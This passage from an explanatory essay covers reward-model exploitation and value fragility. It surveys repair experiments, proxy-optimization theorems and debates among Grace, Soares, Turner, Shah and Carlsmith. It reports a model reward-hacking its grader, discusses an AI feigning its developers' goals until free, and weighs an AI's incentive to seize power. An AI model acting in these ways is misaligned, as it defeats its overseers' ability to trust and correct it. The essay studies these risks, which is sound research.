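The *HARVE* experiments measured a milder version with readable flaws. For each of the eight reward models, *HARVE* selected the three or four kinds of flaw in the legal and policy pairs that the model handled worst, then tested two repairs. The first trained the model further on a mixture of ordinary comparisons and pairs with flawed answers. The second, which gives the paper its name, changed only the model's last layer. It estimated which directions in the model's internal activity were associated with scoring flawed answers too highly, then made the final score less sensitive to those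 directions.

| Version of the reward model | Good answer preferred, targeted flaws | Good answer preferred, other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 80% |
| Further training (better of two mixtures) | 70% | 82% |
| Edited last layer | 86% | 81% |

These are averages across the eight models. They imply that editing raised scores on the targeted flaws by 24 points, somewhat more than the 21 points in the paper's summary. Either gain is large for such a small change, and it suggests that the models already had the information to tell many of these answers apart but gave some of it the wrong weight. Retraining only the last layer had helped toxicity classifiers with identity words in a similar way.

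Neither repair did much to fix flaws the team hadn't targeted. Editing helped most of the models on a separate set of difficult comparisons, but one model's mathematics score fell from 36% to 29%. The tests used fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show how long a chatbot in training would take to find a flaw the repair had missed.

Developers can instead repeat the repair throughout training. They let the chatbot optimize for a while, collect new human judgements of its latest answers, train a new reward model on them, and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If the total distance d is split into k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the final gold score becomes

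d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The extra term, βd ln k, is the gain from collecting new judgements. Each doubling of the number of labelling rounds adds the same amount, so going from two to four adds only as much as going from one to two. The estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. It also leaves α unchanged, so fresh labels would reduce the errors that appear on unfamiliar answers but not those that make every reward model somewhat unreliable from the start.

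## Does an exploitable scorer show that a system's values are fragile?

The reward model that rated nonsense above GPT-5's answers only produced scores. Whether its failure suggests fragile values depends on how an AI system would use what it has learned about values and how harmful the mistakes would be.

### Faces with noses

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that learned values would fail the way Yudkowsky's AI without boredom does. She writes that the same reasoning would make human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look human. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a model trained on many photos doesn't make that kind of mistake. On a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist, almost none of the faces are visibly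 malformed.

Yudkowsky's example removes a whole component, which is a large change, so it is weak evidence about the small errors that Grace expects from training on plenty of data. She also thinks some error would be harmless. People's values differ, probably even after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range. If an AI's values fell within that range, its control of the future should be no worse, on average, than control by some other person. She says it is unknown how close an AI's values would need to be.

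Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, replied that the real test is the image a model rates as most face-like, and he doubted that it would look human. Other readers objected that Grace's claim was about what models learn, not about whether face detectors can withstand an attack.

The two sides were talking about different parts of the same system. The website used two networks trained together. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator scores how much each image looks like a real photo. The portraits come from the generator, and even its most typical output, which one reader produced by setting all the random numbers to zero, is an ordinary face. Soares was asking about the image that would get the highest possible score from something like the discriminator. Nobody in the exchange made that image, but his prediction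 fits what happened when researchers searched for inputs that get extreme scores from text classifiers and reward models.

The portraits are also better evidence about optimization than either side suggested. During training, the generator optimized against a learned scorer, the discriminator, by learning to raise its score. This worked because the discriminator kept learning too, from real photos and the generator's latest fakes. One reader predicted that the faces would turn strange if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued. Developers use the same remedy when they collect fresh human judgements for a reward model. It's easier with faces, since real photos are plentiful and almost anyone can spot a bad fake, but people may not be able to tell whether an AI's most unusual plan is a good one.

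### Typical examples and extreme scores

A system must learn what most examples of a concept look like in order to produce typical ones. Maximizing a score safely requires the score to be right about every option the system might choose, including kinds nobody has seen before. Many systems do something between producing typical examples and maximizing a score.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use a formula that covers the whole range:

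new probability of x = p(x) × e^(k × g(x)) / total

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x before any optimization, g(x) is the value the AI gives it, and k is the optimizing power. Dividing by the total over all outcomes makes the probabilities add up to 1. At k = 0 the system produces typical outcomes, and as k grows it concentrates on the highest-valued one. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach the same distribution if it worked perfectly, where k is 1 divided by the penalty's weight.

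In one example, an AI controls two railway switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to sending both trains straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one train, depending on which, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. The AI assigns the same values to the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1. If we add the assumption that the AI first learned to imitate human operators, it starts by choosing the four settings with probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3.9% and 0.1%, respectively.

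| Optimizing power k | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 14% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.04 |

The AI's values are equally wrong in every row. A little optimization helps because it makes the AI choose the best ordinary setting more often. The crash becomes the AI's main choice only when the optimization is strong enough to outweigh how rarely the operators caused crashes.

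A language model that only imitates text is at the top of this table, and Grace's faces are a fair comparison for it. Reinforcement learning moves a chatbot further down. An agent that writes thousands of plans, scores them with a learned value function and carries out the best one could be further down still. Developers have a reason to move down the table, because they want better results than a typical human plan would produce. The stakes also matter, because an error rate of one in a million is harmless for portraits but could be unacceptable for irreversible decisions.

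### An agent that doesn't want to fool itself

The AI researcher Alex Turner agrees that learned scorers can be exploited. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train one that is secure against an AI as capable as the one it grades. But he denies that an AI with good values would need a secure scorer.

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about whatever she would judge to be hard work, which would give him a reason to look for anything that would fool her. If she instead made him care about working hard, he would have no such reason. He would walk away from a conversation about video games before class if he expected it to distract him during maths, because he would want to learn.

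The second boy still judges his plans, and some of his judgements will be wrong. But on this view, his values guide his search for plans. He considers a few and picks one that seems good, instead of searching all possible plans for the one that produces the strongest feeling of approval, so he isn't searching for errors in his values. If he can foresee that a line of thought would trick him into overrating a plan, he has a reason to avoid it, because being tricked would mean learning less.

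People seem to have exploitable scorers without having fragile values. An image designed to excite the brain's face recognition as much as possible might look monstrous, but that wouldn't show that anyone's love for their family is fragile. So an exploitable scorer inside an agent isn't enough to make the agent's values fail.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the best reply, which is that developers still have to instil the right values. Suppose they want an AI to value diamonds but mistakenly reward it for producing pictures of diamonds. It may come to value the pictures. It would then use its foresight to avoid fooling itself about pictures, and so protect the wrong goal. Similarly, the mother might end up with a boy who values challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

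Shah also thinks that an AI with roughly the right goal would still test the limits of its own concepts. An AI that runs a vast number of diamond factories might find a slightly cheaper process that adds impurities. Even a tiny saving is worth a lot at that scale, so the AI keeps checking how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Turner replies that this AI is trying to get the boundary right, whereas an AI that aims for high scores benefits from getting it wrong.

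Turner is more convincing about how an agent plans, but Shah's point about training is harder to dismiss. The small language model learned to answer every maths problem with one empty sentence because the sentence scored well and training reinforced it. This didn't require any wish to deceive the grader. A scorer's mistakes can therefore shape what a system learns to do, even if the finished system never looks for them. But the experiment produced a useless habit, and it doesn't show that the same process would give a more capable system a lasting bad goal.

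### Knowing what people value and caring about it

An AI could have an accurate model of human values and still pursue something else, just as a con artist can understand exactly what his victims want without wanting it for them. Many people who worry about advanced AI say this was always their main concern. They expect a superintelligent system to learn what people care about without coming to care about it.

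If they are right, tests of scorers don't address the question. A system could judge every test case correctly because it understands what the testers want, even if it doesn't share their goals. Grace accepts that training might produce a system that pretends to share its developers' goals until it is free to pursue its own, which could be almost anything. In that case, it would not be reassuring that the system's model of human values had only a small error. A broken scorer also wouldn't prove that a system has bad values, unless the scorer helped to train the system or guides its choices.

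Others reply that knowledge and motivation are connected in practice. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay treated the problem largely as one of communicating a category such as "good" through examples. If a model learns that category early, developers may be able to train it to act on what it already knows. The dispute is then about whether AI systems will understand human values before they become too capable for anyone to change their goals. The large language models' high scores on HateCheck show an early grasp of one small part of those values, but they are not evidence about motivation.

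### When a close proxy has a bad maximum

Mathematical work helps separate dangerous errors from mild ones. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* studies a proxy that ignores some of the features people care about, using a model from a 2020 paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, each feature has a lowest possible level, and resources are limited, so at some point having more of one feature means having less of another. Maximizing the proxy drives every ignored feature to its lowest level, because if one were any higher, the optimizer could cut it and use the resources for a feature the proxy includes.

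In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, so the true value is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends up with x = 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers the world's value from 6 to 4.25 if it started with 3 of each, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it started with 2 of each.

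Ignoring something valuable therefore doesn't always leave people worse off than before. It does under a condition Neth calls Actual Balance. Some ignored feature must now be above its minimum, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum must be worse than the present one. The world with 3 of each meets this condition, but the world with 2 of each doesn't. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that every best possible world keeps some ignored feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome, but it doesn't necessarily make things worse than they are now.

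Neth prefers these conditions to the one in the 2020 paper, which rules out any value function with a limit on how bad things can get. That condition also guarantees harm only if the ignored features can fall far enough. All these results describe where optimization ends, and none shows when the decline begins.

Grace's objection is that trained models rarely leave a feature out. In the same example, an optimizer that counts both features but gives happiness too much weight does much less damage:

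| Weight on happiness compared with beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0% |
| 2 times | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 3% |
| 10 times | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 | 24% |
| Beauty ignored | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 36% |

Even with unlimited optimization, doubling one weight reduces the value by only 3%. This supports Grace, but the size of the loss depends on how the features trade off. Cross and colleagues prove that an AI can care about all the right things and still choose the worst of the efficient outcomes (those where nothing can improve without something else getting worse). In their example, a restaurant's AI cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but might give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

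Their starkest result concerns a different kind of error. Suppose n numbers between 0 and 1 describe the state of the world. The state's true value, f, and the value the AI assigns it, g, both range from 0 to 1 and change continuously. Developers sample states to make sure that the probability of f and g differing by more than α is below β. However small α and β are, some g will pass this test and still be catastrophic. As the power to optimize g grows without limit, the true value falls to 0, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimization.

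The proof builds g by copying f and adding a spike at the world's worst state, so that g reaches 1 there. After a few other adjustments, g is highest only at that state. The spike can be so thin that the developers' samples almost never land on it. In a world with a finite number of states, one error can be enough to make the worst state score highest. For example, a railway with 20 switches has about a million settings, and if none is perfect, the AI only has to misjudge the worst one.

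This proves that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues describe the spiked function as not particularly natural. Estimating its probability would require knowing which functions training favours. Even if training favours simple functions, the estimate depends on how you measure simplicity. The experiments provide some of the missing evidence. The nonsense that outscored GPT-5's answers is much like a spike, and it appeared in a reward model that nobody had designed to fail.

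A limit on the largest error would prevent this kind of disaster. If g is never more than ε away from f, the state that maximizes g can be at most 2ε worse than the best one, because g's score can be at most ε too high for the chosen state and at most ε too low for the best state. So g has to be close to f in every state the optimizer can reach. A low average error doesn't guarantee that, and neither do sampled tests alone, however many there are.

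### What else value fragility needs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states value fragility as the claim that if two agents would hold slightly different values after reflection, a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will be worth little by the other's. He separates this claim from several assumptions that people often add without noticing, but he doesn't try to settle whether it is true.

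One assumption is that the AI's values are only slightly wrong. The standard example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, has values very far from ours, so even moderate success would leave people with almost nothing. An AI with slightly odd ideas of helpfulness and honesty is a better test. Its actions might look much like those of a well-behaved AI until strong optimization made them differ. Carlsmith thinks the argument probably requires some extreme optimization, but how much is an open question.

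The AI must also have goals that it would push to extremes. The paperclip example assumes an AI that always wants more resources, cares about the distant future as much as the present, and cares only about outcomes. An AI might instead accept limits on its own conduct, or get 99% of what it wants from a small share of the available resources. It would then have much less reason to fight for the rest.

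Carlsmith hasn't found a strong argument that a future with several powerful agents would be safer than one with a single ruler, though many people expect it to be. The agents might bargain and end up acting like a single agent with a combined goal, which could still differ from ours.

If any small difference in values ruins an optimized future, then a future shaped entirely by another person's values could be nearly worthless to you. Aligning AI with one person's values wouldn't solve that problem. If this conclusion seems implausible, that is a reason to doubt either that values are so fragile or that people would optimize so hard.

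Carlsmith also asks how fragility would affect an AI's decision to seize power. If takeover were very easy, an AI might have enough reason to attempt it even if values are not fragile. If it were difficult and risky, fragility could matter a great deal, because an AI with values slightly different from humans' might see a future run by humans as almost worthless and so have little to lose by trying. Credible promises to share power could weaken that motive by giving the AI something to lose.
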